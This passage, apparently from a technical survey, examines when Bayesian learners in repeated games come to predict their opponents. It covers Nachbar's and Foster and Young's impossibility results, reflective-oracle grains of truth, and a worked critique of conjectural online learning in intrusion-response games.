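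Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore asks whether players could be open-minded about some smaller set of strategies, which he calls conventional. He wants the players to learn to predict play whatever conventional strategies they use, and he wants each player to have a conventional best response. If both conditions held, the players would choose conventional strategies, learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium.

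A set containing only one equilibrium would satisfy both requirements trivially, but choosing it would mean assuming what the theory is supposed to explain. Nachbar rules this out by requiring the conventional sets to be *neutral*. They may not depend on the payoffs and must be defined the same way for every player. Relabelling the actions of a conventional strategy must give another conventional strategy. Giving a player more actions may not shrink his set. For every conventional strategy that randomises, some conventional pure strategy must use only actions that the randomising strategy might use. Sets defined by a limit on complexity, such as all strategies that a finite program can carry out, are neutral.

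He proves that the two requirements then conflict in every repeated game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, if the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors and the battle of the sexes, they conflict no matter how patient the players are.

Matching pennies shows why. Player 1 wins 1 if the two pennies match, and player 2 wins 1 if they differ. Suppose a pure conventional strategy $s$ is a best response to player 1's prior. Flipping its actions gives player 2 a strategy that mismatches $s$ in every round, and by neutrality this strategy is also conventional. If player 2 used it against $s$, player 1 would lose every round. If player 1 could learn to predict player 2's play, he would at some point foresee a long run of losses and do better by tossing a coin, so $s$ would not have been a best response. Randomising does not avoid this problem,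 since a randomised strategy can be a best response only if the pure strategies it mixes are too.

Enlarging the set does not remove the conflict, because a player who can predict more strategies has a more complicated best response that exploits those predictions, and this response falls outside the larger set too. In the 1997 published version, Nachbar describes the result as a paradox in which each player chooses a strategy that his opponent was certain he would not play.

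He works through a case in which the conventional strategies are heads always, tails always and a fair coin toss every round, and each player gives all three some weight. A best response for player 1 is to play either action in the first round and then copy player 2's first action forever. Player 2's best response is to play the opposite of player 1's first action forever. If both start with heads, player 1 wins the first round but loses every later one, because player 1 keeps playing heads while player 2 switches to tails.

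Player 1 has seen one head and one tail, so by Bayes' rule he has ruled out both constant strategies and is certain that player 2 is tossing a fair coin. No run of tails can change his mind, because he has no other strategy left to consider. After 100 rounds, her last 99 actions have a probability of about one in $10^{30}$ under his model, yet he is still indifferent between heads and tails. Whichever player wins the first round loses every later round in the same way.

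The result resembles what happens in *fictitious play*, a learning model in which each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. Nachbar notes that this is equivalent to impatient Bayesian play with a prior over opponents who use the same probabilities in every round. The candidate set is misspecified because neither player behaves that way. In matching pennies, the posterior still settles on 50:50, and the frequencies of heads and tails approach those of the Nash equilibrium, although typically neither player ever randomises. In some larger games, beliefs never settle, and play follows cycles that an outside observer would notice at once but that the players' candidate set does not include.

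Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the impossibility result to other diversity requirements. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that these requirements are stronger than necessary, because convergence to Nash equilibrium only requires that players can learn to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Norman shows that this weaker requirement is consistent with optimisation in many of the games that Nachbar covers, including coordination games.

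The reply is persuasive when the players want the same thing. In a coordination game, always mismatching $s$ would hurt the player who did it, so it matters little if the opponent cannot learn that strategy. But in matching pennies, player 2 wants to mismatch $s$.

### Foster and Young's objection

Nachbar's argument depends on what counts as a reasonable set of strategies. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, put no restriction on priors and do not require the players to be Bayesian. Instead, they make the payoffs in matching pennies slightly uncertain by adding a small random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution, to each payoff once before the game starts. Each player knows the distribution but sees only their own payoffs.

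Suppose the players care only about the current round. A rational player randomises only if she is indifferent between heads and tails, which requires her forecast of the opponent's play to equal one particular number determined by her payoffs. She has at most one forecast for each possible history. There are about a million histories after ten rounds, and only countably many over the whole game. Because the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, with probability one none of her forecasts equals that number. She and her opponent therefore each play heads for sure or tails for sure in every round.

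So one player loses each round. The winner was certain to take the action he took, but the loser gave it a probability not much above one half, or he would have played the other way. The loser's forecast is therefore wrong by about one half in every round.

Patient players are harder to handle, because they might follow conditional patterns that are predictable without any randomising. Foster and Young assume that both players predict well over a long stretch and derive a contradiction:

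- Either player can guarantee an expected payoff of about zero by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs always add up to about zero. Both players must therefore expect to earn about zero.
- If one of them were nearly certain to take some action, the other would foresee it, win that round and toss coins afterwards. That would earn clearly more than zero.
- So both must genuinely randomise in every round of the stretch, which means that both are indifferent between their actions each time. The payoffs for which this is possible have total probability zero.

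The theorem holds for any discount factors below 1 and any rule that learns only from observed actions. With probability one, at least one player's mean squared forecast error does not go to zero, and play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also extends to small perturbations of every finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability.

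Suppose each player starts with the best possible prior, the correct distribution of the other's payoffs, and in every round correctly works out what an opponent would do on average over the payoffs still possible. Even then, these forecasts are right about the population of opponents but wrong about almost every individual opponent. This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer, because their premise fails for almost every draw of the payoffs. An outside observer who looked only at long-run frequencies might still see something very like equilibrium.

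### Strategy classes that contain their own best responses

The prisoner's dilemma players above had priors that contained the truth, but their set of candidate strategies was tiny. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that if the set also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response lies outside the set, so the priors no longer contain the truth. They sought a large class of strategies that contains the best response to a prior over the whole class.

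The obstacle is that if each player's program simulates the other's, neither ever finishes. A *reflective oracle* avoids this by answering programs' questions about programs, including ones that consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. A program could try to refute the oracle by asking whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then doing the opposite. But the oracle may randomise its answer when the probability is exactly $p$. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time and there is no contradiction.

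Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* to complete the argument for repeated games, which Leike and colleagues had not fully proved. Their class contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including every computable strategy. The programs can be listed one after another, so a prior can give every strategy in the class a positive weight. Such a mixture is itself in the class, and the oracle makes it possible to compute a best response to it. When two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer breaks the tie. The players' priors therefore contain the strategies they actually choose, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. In matching pennies, impatient players end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

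The construction avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating one part of neutrality. The class contains a strategy that, in round $t$, consults the oracle about the $t$-th program on the list and plays against its answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so in some round it takes an action that this strategy would never take in that round. Some randomising strategies therefore have no pure counterpart in the class. Few people would call a learner closed-minded for this, so avoiding the theorem this way seems fair.

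The answer to Foster and Young is weaker. Wyeth and colleagues allow only payoffs that a program can compute, which lets the oracle adjust the mixture so that the two actions have exactly equal values. But there are only countably many such payoffs, so a continuous distribution gives them total probability zero. The construction therefore gives no guarantee for almost all the payoffs that Foster and Young draw.

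It also requires all players to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues admit is hard to justify. A program can approximate a suitable oracle ever more closely, but it can never determine how close it is. The grain of truth may also be very small. If a prior gives a 1,000-bit program a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the bound on the total divergence is 693 nats, which allows almost 35,000 forecasts off by 0.1.

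Both papers also cover players who do not know the game and see only their own observations and rewards, as in a partially observed game. Bayes-optimal players can go wrong even with a grain of truth, because they may never try an action that they think could do permanent damage. Thompson sampling solves this if each player keeps to one draw from the posterior for long enough before drawing again. The probability that any given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response then tends to 1.

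This stretch has to cover most of the future the player cares about. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 44 rounds carry 99% of the remaining weight. Hammar and colleagues' defender redraws her conjecture every round, so the theorem does not cover her. The standard of success is also lenient, since it compares the player's strategy with the best one from her current position. A player whose experiments have left her badly off still counts as optimal if she plays as well as possible from there.

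### Posteriors over opponent types

Researchers who build programs to interact with unknown partners usually start from a short list of hypothetical behaviours, called types. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) examines when a posterior over such a list becomes correct. In its games, the state changes from round to round, and all players see the state and one another's actions. A type can be any rule for choosing actions based on the full history, including one that learns.

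If the opponent's type is fixed and is one of the types the learner considers, and the learner's prior gives each of those types positive probability, the learner's predictions become correct. Albrecht and colleagues derive this from Kalai and Lehrer's result by treating changes of state as the moves of an additional player, which turns the game into one with a single state.

The posterior may still not converge to the opponent's true type. In one of their examples, the opponent cooperates until the learner defects. After each defection, he switches to defecting forever with probability $\lambda$, which the learner believes is either 0.1 or 0.5. If she never defects, the odds don't change. If he switches after her first defection, the odds in favour of 0.5 rise to 5 to 1 and stay there, because his later play gives no more information about $\lambda$. When the true value is 0.1, her first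 defection has a one in ten chance of leading to this outcome.

If the opponent's type is drawn afresh every round, the ordinary posterior can break down. Suppose one type always plays A and the other always plays B. Once the learner has seen both actions, both types have likelihood zero and the posterior is undefined, as it was for the defender with the day-only and night-only intruders. Albrecht and colleagues consider a *sum posterior*, which adds the probabilities that a type gave to the observed actions instead of multiplying them. In the A and B example, this recovers the right proportions of the two types.

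The sum posterior fails in other cases. If the opponent always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, the sum posterior settles on 2/3 for the true type and 1/3 for the other, while the ordinary posterior on the true type goes to 1. Albrecht and colleagues guarantee the sum posterior's correctness only when the types, on average over time, stop randomising and stop overlapping in the actions they choose. A learner therefore has to know something about how the opponent's type is assigned before she can choose a method of learning it.

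### When the opponent has beliefs about a hidden state

Albrecht and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to games in which players see neither the state nor one another's actions directly. The standard model for a single player in that setting is Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's *interactive POMDP*, in which the player holds joint beliefs about the state and the opponent, who also has beliefs. In 2006 they extended Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result to this model.

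The candidate set must now include the opponent's possible initial beliefs, which form a continuum. One approximate method tracks only a finite set of initial beliefs and the later beliefs they could lead to. Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, point out that absolute continuity requires this set to include the opponent's true initial belief, which the player often doesn't know.

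A gap in the set can quickly destroy the player's beliefs, as a small example shows. An intruder does not know whether a server is real or a decoy. Each round he gets a hint that is right 80% of the time. He attacks once he is 90% sure that the server is real, and leaves once he is 90% sure that it is a decoy. Each hint multiplies or divides his odds that the server is real by 4. If he starts at 50%, he needs two more hints for "real" than for "decoy" before he attacks, and if he starts at 20%, he needs three more.

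The defender considers only these two starting points and sees any attack when it happens. The attacker actually starts at 80%, and one hint is enough to make him attack. If the server is real, there is an 80% chance that he attacks after the first round. Both of her candidates give that attack zero probability, so if it happens, Bayes' rule gives her no posterior.

She would not have needed his exact initial belief. One candidate between 70% and 87% would have been enough, because any starting point in that range leads to the same behaviour as 80%. Noise would also have kept her posterior well defined. If she saw only alerts, which always have positive probability under both candidates, she could keep updating, but her posterior would settle on whichever wrong starting point fitted the alerts better.

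Adding more starting points takes a lot of computation, because the set of beliefs to track grows exponentially with the number of rounds the player plans ahead. Hoang and Low avoid tracking the opponent's beliefs by having their player assume that he sees the state perfectly and thinks that she does too. Her model is misspecified whenever his view is imperfect, but they prove that the resulting loss in her payoff is at most proportional to the error in predicting his actions. They expect that error to be small if both players have accurate observations and their actions have predictable effects. The defender does not meet that condition, because the alerts are wrong in one round out of five.

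## Opponents with private information

Hoang and Low's player avoids tracking the opponent's beliefs by assuming that the opponent sees the state. Li and colleagues' player instead assumes that the opponent acts on the same belief about the state as she does. This assumption keeps the computation small, but it can lead her to reject the correct model of the opponent even when it is among the models she considers.

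Players who start with the same belief about the state and then receive different observations soon hold different beliefs. To predict her opponent, a player needs a belief about his belief. If he is also trying to predict her, she needs a belief about his belief about her belief, and so on forever. Game theorists call this a belief hierarchy. Earlier methods mostly avoided it by restricting the game. Some required one player to see everything the other sees, so that he can work out her belief. Others required all observations to be public, or had the players use only the information they have in common. Li and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such restriction.

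### Conjectural online learning

They call their method conjectural online learning. The player knows the rules of the game and describes the opponent by a parameter from a finite list of candidates. In the main version, the parameter is the number of rounds he plans ahead. Each round then has five steps:

1. The player receives her observation and updates her state belief, using the strategy she conjectured for the opponent in the previous round.
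2. She updates her posterior over the candidates by Bayes' rule.
3. She draws a new conjecture from the posterior.
4. She puts herself in the opponent's place and works out what someone with that parameter would do against her own latest strategy.
5. She plans her reply to that strategy and takes the first action of the plan.

In the last two steps she plans by *rollout*. The player chooses actions for the next $\ell$ rounds to minimise

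$$E\Big[\sum_{j=t}^{t+\ell-1}\gamma^{\,j-t}c_j+\gamma^{\,\ell}J(b_{t+\ell})\Big]$$

where $c_j$ is her cost in round $j$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $J(b)$ estimates her later costs if she has state belief $b$ and follows some simple base strategy from then on. In most of the simulations by Hammar and colleagues, the defender's base strategy is to recover the servers once the probability that at least one is compromised reaches 75%. They estimate $J$ by simulating 100 games of 50 rounds.

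If the conjecture is right, planning in this way never does worse than the base strategy. Hammar and colleagues also bound the gap between the resulting cost and the best possible cost. If the conjecture predicts the next $\ell$ rounds correctly, this gap is at most $2\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap for the base strategy. Most of their simulations use $\gamma=0.99$ and $\ell=1$, which makes the factor 198, so the bound adds nothing to the first guarantee. The factor falls below 1 only if the player looks at least 528 rounds ahead, and computing time grows exponentially with $\ell$. The evidence that planning one round ahead improves on the base strategy therefore comes from the simulations.

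The shortcut enters in the second step. Let $b$ be the player's state belief in the previous round and $a$ her last action, with $f$ and $z$ the transition and observation probabilities as before. Candidate $\theta$ gives observation $o$ the probability

$$q_\theta(o)=\sum_{s,s'}\sum_{a'}z(o\mid s)\,f(s\mid s',a,a')\,\pi_\theta(a'\mid b)\,b(s')$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a'\mid b)$ is the probability that an opponent with parameter $\theta$ takes action $a'$ when his belief about the state is $b$. But $b$ is the learner's belief, and the opponent acts on his own belief.

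### How the true parameter can lose

In one example, the state in each round is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The opponent receives a signal that matches the state 90% of the time. He acts with probability 0.9 if his belief that the state is 1 is at or above a threshold, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. The learner gets no signal, so her own belief is always 0.6, but she sees whether he acts. She knows everything except the threshold, which she thinks is either 0.1 or 0.8. The true threshold is 0.8.

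A signal for state 1 raises the opponent's belief in state 1 to 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and a signal for state 0 lowers it to about 0.14. He gets the signal for state 1 in 58% of rounds, so he acts in 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 56.4% of rounds.

The learner applies both thresholds to her own belief of 0.6. An opponent with a threshold of 0.1 would then act 90% of the time, and one with a threshold of 0.8 would act 10% of the time. Both forecasts are poor, but 90% is the better one. Each act multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong threshold by 9, and each round without an act divides them by 9. The log odds therefore drift towards the wrong threshold by

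$$(0.564-0.436)\ln 9\approx0.281$$

nats per round. If he acts in 56 of the first 100 rounds, the odds reach $9^{12}$, or about 280 billion to 1, against the truth.

A better-informed opponent makes the error worse. With a perfect signal, he would act in 58% of rounds, and the gap would grow to 0.352 nats. With no signal, he would share the learner's belief of 0.6 and act in 10% of rounds, and the true threshold would fit better by 1.76 nats per round. The shortcut works when the players' beliefs agree, but it fails here because the opponent knows something the learner doesn't.

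It also stops her from learning about the state by watching him. The true probability that the state is 1 is 0.87 after he acts and 0.25 after he doesn't. But she stays at 0.6 whatever he does, because in her model his action depends only on a belief she already has.

The learner is misspecified even though the true threshold is on her list. To predict what she will observe, each of her candidate models combines a threshold with the assumption that the opponent shares her belief. None of these models gives the correct forecast of 56.4%.

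### Averaging over what the opponent may know

The learner can correct this by working out the opponent's belief after each signal he might have seen, applying the threshold to each belief, and averaging over the signals. A threshold of 0.8 then gives 56.4%, the true frequency. A threshold of 0.1 gives 90%, because even a belief of 0.14 is above 0.1. The expected log-likelihood is now higher for the true threshold, 0.8, than for 0.1, by 0.378 nats per round.

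Li and colleagues use this kind of average themselves in the second half of their paper. There the state is a fresh draw in every round, and the players see each other's actions. If $z'(o'\mid s)$ is the probability that the opponent receives signal $o'$ in state $s$, the learner's forecast of his action is

$$q_\theta(a')=\sum_s b(s)\sum_{o'}z'(o'\mid s)\,\pi_\theta(a'\mid o')$$

This formula is presented as what the general formula becomes in the special case, but it is a different calculation. The general formula applies the opponent's strategy to the learner's belief, while this one applies it to each signal the opponent may have received. With this formula, the true parameter has a divergence of zero, so the failure in the illustration cannot happen.

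Averaging cannot distinguish between candidates that behave the same way. Any threshold between 0.15 and 0.93 produces the same behaviour as 0.8, so the learner can find out how the opponent responds to his signals but not his exact threshold.

Poker players need the same averaging because a player who folds doesn't show his cards. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* applies it to Kuhn poker, a two-player game with only a king, a queen and a jack. Suppose the learner bets with the king and her opponent folds. Before he acted, he was equally likely to hold the queen or the jack. If a candidate strategy folds the queen 30% of the time and the jack 80% of the time, a fold has probability 55% under that strategy, the average of the two. When he calls, both players show their cards, so over many hands the learner can work out how he plays each card.

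The paper proves that the posterior concentrates on the opponent's true strategy under two conditions. The learner must have a set of strategies that produce observations which together identify the opponent's strategy, and she must keep using each of them in a positive fraction of hands. If she always plays the best response to her current model, she may not meet the second condition. For example, a learner who never bets doesn't find out how her opponent responds to a bet.

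In simulations against 100 randomly drawn opponents, a method that searches all possible strategies for the one with the highest posterior density won an average of 0.573 per hand after 3,000 hands. A player who knew the opponent's strategy would have won 0.576. Three methods that chose among ten sampled strategies won between 0.537 and 0.557, because the true strategy was almost never among their ten.

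Mixing the sampled strategies does not solve the problem either. In the paper's example, the learner plays rock–paper–scissors against an opponent who picks each move a third of the time. The learner considers three strategies whose average is exactly the opponent's, but the posterior concentrates on the one that fits best by itself, which plays rock 20% of the time and the other two moves 40% each.

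*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports the same pattern with more data. It measures the KL divergence between what the learner would observe against the true opponent and against the fitted model. Methods with a fixed library of strategies stopped improving against opponents that the library could not represent. A method called OISR kept improving, and its divergence fell on average by a factor of 8.9 with the last tenfold increase in data. The learner chose her actions uniformly at random, which gives the data variation that it might lack if she always took her best action.

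Averaging is easy in these examples because each round or hand starts afresh. In a game with a lasting hidden state, the opponent's belief depends on everything he has seen. If he gets one of two signals per round, there are about a million possible sequences after 20 rounds, and when the state changes over time, almost every sequence may leave him with a different belief. The learner would have to track a probability for each combination of state and opponent's belief. Li and colleagues' shortcut avoids this, but it can also keep her from learning the true model.

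### The theorem

Since Bayesian consistency can fail when the players' beliefs differ, Li and colleagues prove a weaker result. Let $\nu_t$ be the empirical occupancy, here the fraction of the first $t$ rounds spent at each pair of state beliefs, hers and his. Let $K(\theta,\nu_t)$ be the KL divergence of candidate $\theta$ from the truth, averaged with these weights, and $K^*(\nu_t)$ the smallest value, which the consistent conjectures attain. The theorem assumes a finite list, a full-support prior and, for every possible observation, at least one candidate that allows it. Then, with probability one,

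$$\sum_\theta\big(K(\theta,\nu_t)-K^*(\nu_t)\big)\,\mu_{t+1}(\theta)\;\longrightarrow\;0$$

Each term is a candidate's excess divergence times its posterior weight, so no term can be negative. The candidates whose excess is at least $\varepsilon$ therefore have total weight at most the sum divided by $\varepsilon$. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, this weight goes to zero as the sum does. In the threshold illustration, the divergences are 0.738 for the wrong threshold and 1.020 for the true one, so the theorem implies that the learner rejects the true threshold.

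*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) uses *consistent conjecture* in the same sense. In its games, each player sees only a noisy total of the other players' actions, weighted by how strongly each one affects her. When the noise is normally distributed with known variance, the consistent conjecture is the one whose predicted total is closest to the true average.

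The theorem does not imply that the posterior converges. If the occupancy keeps changing, the best fit can change with it. The defender who switches detectors in ever longer blocks alternates between being nearly certain of one model and nearly certain of another, while the weighted excess still tends to zero. Li and colleagues also state that the posterior concentrates on the consistent conjectures. This is slightly more than they prove, because a candidate whose excess shrinks like $1/t$ can keep a fixed share of the weight, as happens with the strictly alternating coin.

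It also does not imply that the occupancy converges. Li and colleagues show that if the players' empirical strategies converge, the limit is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but their result covers only repeated games in which the state is drawn afresh each round and players care only about the current round. The state beliefs are then independent draws too, so the occupancy converges automatically. Hammar and colleagues study games in which the state persists. They make a stationary occupancy part of their definition of equilibrium and warn that such an equilibrium may not exist.

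Their example of this does not work, however. It has a single server, and alerts sound exactly when the server is clean. The defender's best-fitting candidate is the correct one. She waits while alerts sound. When the intruder breaks in, the alerts stop and she recovers the server. She spends half of the rounds at each of her two beliefs, which agrees with the formula Hammar and colleagues derive. A better example is the bettor on a fair coin who considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as possible probabilities of heads. The bettor's share of bets on heads never settles.

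The proof of the equilibrium result also has a gap when conjectures fit the data equally well. It treats each action as a best response to the whole posterior, but the learner responds to a single draw from it. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the opponent sees it. The learner believes he acts either exactly when the state is 1 or exactly when it is 0. Her first option has a loss of 0 if the first strategy is true and 1 if the second is, her second option has these losses reversed, and her third always has a loss of 0.4. She sees his actions but not her losses. He acts in half of the rounds under either strategy, so if she starts with even odds, they stay even. The third option is then the best response to her posterior, since the other two each have an expected loss of 0.5, but she never chooses it because it is not the best response to either strategy alone.

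A player who samples her conjecture from her posterior takes each of the first two options half the time and never takes the third. Her empirical strategy converges, but it is not part of a Berk–Nash equilibrium because no single belief makes both of those options optimal. Under her actual posterior, both have an expected cost of 0.5, so she should always take the third option.

### Gaps in the bounds

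The theorem's proof uses the martingale argument for dependent observations, which requires a bound on the log-likelihood ratios. Li and colleagues bound only the logarithm of the true probability. Their proof does not extend to the candidate's log-probability, which has no such bound, although they write that the two parts "share the same proof".

In this setting the gap can make the theorem false. Suppose that the players hold some pair of beliefs only in the first round, and that at this pair one candidate gives probability zero to an event whose true probability is 10%. The event does not happen, so the candidate is not eliminated. If it predicts later observations better than its rivals, the posterior concentrates on it. But its divergence $K$ is infinite in every later round, because the first round keeps a weight of $1/t$ in the occupancy, so the sum in the theorem is infinite too.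 The assumptions allow this as long as some other candidate gives the event a positive probability.

The part of the proof that bounds the true probabilities also drops a denominator that is less than 1, and so wrongly concludes that the variance of the log-probability is at most 1. For example, if one alert level has probability one half and the rest is spread evenly over 1,000 others, the variance is about 12. The error is harmless because the variance is still finite when there are finitely many possible observations.

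Hammar and colleagues add two assumptions in their longer paper. At each belief, a single function with a finite mean must bound the log-likelihood ratios of all candidates, and the log-probabilities must vary smoothly with the belief. With finitely many possible observations, these assumptions together keep the ratios bounded. But Hammar and colleagues state them only for candidate values of the game's parameters, while the first half of their theorem applies to candidate planning horizons.

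The second assumption also excludes threshold strategies, under which a tiny change in belief can change the action. Hammar and colleagues themselves prove that, with a single server, the attacker has a best response that is a threshold strategy if the defender also uses one and the attacker would attack when the defender is certain that the server is clean.

A simpler condition would be enough for the intrusion game, namely that every alert level is possible in every state. The ratios then stay bounded whatever strategies the players use, as they did when every forecast lay between 20% and 80%. The estimated alert distributions may not meet this condition, because Hammar and colleagues had only about four measurements for each of 26,178 possible alert levels, and an unsmoothed estimate could easily give some levels probability zero in some states.

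### Which probabilities generate the data

The theorem has a second problem, which is harder to repair. The martingale argument requires the "true" probability in the log-likelihood ratio to be the one that actually generates the observations. Li and colleagues define it as

$$p(o)=\sum_{s,s'}\sum_{a'}z(o\mid s)\,f(s\mid s',a,a')\,\pi(a'\mid b')\,b(s')$$

where $\pi$ is the opponent's actual strategy and $b'$ his state belief. His action comes from his belief, as it should, but the state comes from hers. Someone who knew his belief would usually know more about the state than she does, so this is generally not the law that produces the data.

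In another example, a server starts each night clean or compromised with equal probability. The intruder knows which, but the defender doesn't. The intruder attacks if his probability that the server is compromised is below a threshold, and an attack always succeeds. An alert then sounds with probability 0.8 if the server is compromised and 0.2 if it is clean. The true threshold is 0.3, and the defender considers two values possible, 0.3 and 0.7.

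The intruder attacks on nights when the server is clean and has no need to when it is already compromised. The server is therefore always compromised by the time the alert might sound, and alerts sound on 80% of nights. The defender predicts his actions by applying each possible threshold to her own belief of 0.5. She expects alerts on 80% of nights if the threshold is 0.7, because he would attack, and on 50% if it is 0.3, because he would wait. Her posterior therefore converges to 0.7, the wrong threshold, and the log odds in its favor grow by an average of 0.193 nats per night.

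According to the theorem, the defender's belief should converge to the true threshold. On clean nights, the formula for $p(o)$ gives the correct 80%. On compromised nights, it combines the intruder's decision to wait with the defender's belief that the server may be clean, and gives 50%. The divergence from this mixture is 0.096 for the true threshold and 0.112 for the wrong one, so the true threshold is the consistent conjecture. The theorem is therefore wrong as stated, even though every alert has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and no ratio is large.

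The formula did not go wrong in the first illustration because the learner there saw the opponent's actions directly. Given his belief, the formula assigns those actions the right probability whatever the state.

One can repair the theorem by replacing $p(o)$ with the true probability of the learner's next observation given only what she has seen, which averages over the state and the opponent's belief together. The martingale argument then works, and for a finite list with bounded ratios the posterior moves to the candidates whose average divergence from these probabilities is close to the smallest. But these probabilities can depend on her whole history, so the fraction of rounds spent at each pair of beliefs no longer determines which candidates fit best. Any definition of equilibrium that relies on those fractions would have to change.

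Hammar and colleagues avoid this mismatch because their attacker sees everything. His strategy depends on the actual state and on the defender's state belief, which he can compute, and their formula sums over the states correctly. But their proof wrongly treats the defender's state belief as the correct distribution of the state given her observations, even though she computes it from her conjecture.

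The opening example of the patient and aggressive intruders shows how much this can matter. After one alert, the server is compromised with probability 0.31 if the intruder is patient and 0.80 if he is aggressive. Suppose he is patient, but the defender currently conjectures that he is aggressive. If she leaves the server alone, the true probability that another alert comes next is 43%. The proof gives 69% because it starts from her belief of 0.80, even though it uses the patient intruder's true attack rate.

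This error fades if her conjectures eventually settle on the truth and the state can change, because her wrong belief is then gradually corrected. It matters more for the theorem's predictions when she does not find the truth. A defender can avoid it by keeping a separate state belief for each candidate. With two to eight candidates, as in the experiments, this should take little time compared with planning.

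### The intrusion-response experiments

Hammar and colleagues measured the alerts by running ten types of intrusion on their replica of a 64-server network. They then simulated the game (with 10 servers, according to their list of settings) and averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

The defender needed 5 rounds to decide whether the attacker planned one round ahead or two. In another test, she knew how far ahead he planned but not whether 9 or 12 clients were using the network, and she needed 18 rounds to learn that there were 12. When she was uncertain about both how far ahead he planned and how often his attacks succeeded, she learned how far ahead he planned much faster. Hammar and colleagues think this is because she had fewer candidates for it.

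The time to convergence grew quickly with the number of planning horizons she considered. Averaged over three runs, it was 6.7 minutes with two candidate horizons, 11.4 with three, 39.1 with four and 137.3 with eight. With one planning horizon and 192 candidates for the game's parameters, it was only 29.9 minutes, probably because simulating an opponent who plans further ahead takes exponentially longer, while checking one more parameter value adds little computation. Fictitious play needed about 4,800 minutes, but Hammar and colleagues caution against a direct comparison because it looks for a Nash equilibrium and assumes that the players have correct models.

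The posterior that never settled when the number of clients kept changing does not contradict the theorem, which requires fixed parameters.

In the last experiment on the replica, the defender had to decide which traffic to block, and the mix of alerts changed once. For the first 50 rounds, a high-priority alert was 6 times as likely from the attacker's traffic as from a client's, and afterwards only 2.7 times as likely. Hammar and colleagues compared conjectural online learning with two versions of Snort, a widely used system that blocks traffic according to fixed rules. One version blocked traffic with high-priority alerts and the other blocked traffic with medium-priority alerts. Of the three methods, conjectural online learning was one of the two that blocked the least client traffic and one of the two that blocked the most attack traffic. It also adapted when the mix changed.

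Bayes' rule has to undo old evidence before it can favour a new model, so an early change is an easy test. If the defender saw one client's traffic per round, 50 rounds would give her about 22 nats of evidence for the first mix, and cancelling that evidence would take about 39 more rounds. If the change came after 5,000 rounds, it would take about 3,900 more rounds.

None of these experiments tests the failure in the threshold illustration. The simulated attacker sees everything in the game and knows how far ahead the defender plans and what she conjectures. He therefore knows her belief about the state, and she only has to average over the state itself, which the method already does. Testing the failure would require an attacker with private, incomplete evidence, such as one who must guess from unreliable scans which servers the defender has recovered. Hammar and colleagues leave less capable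 attackers to future work.
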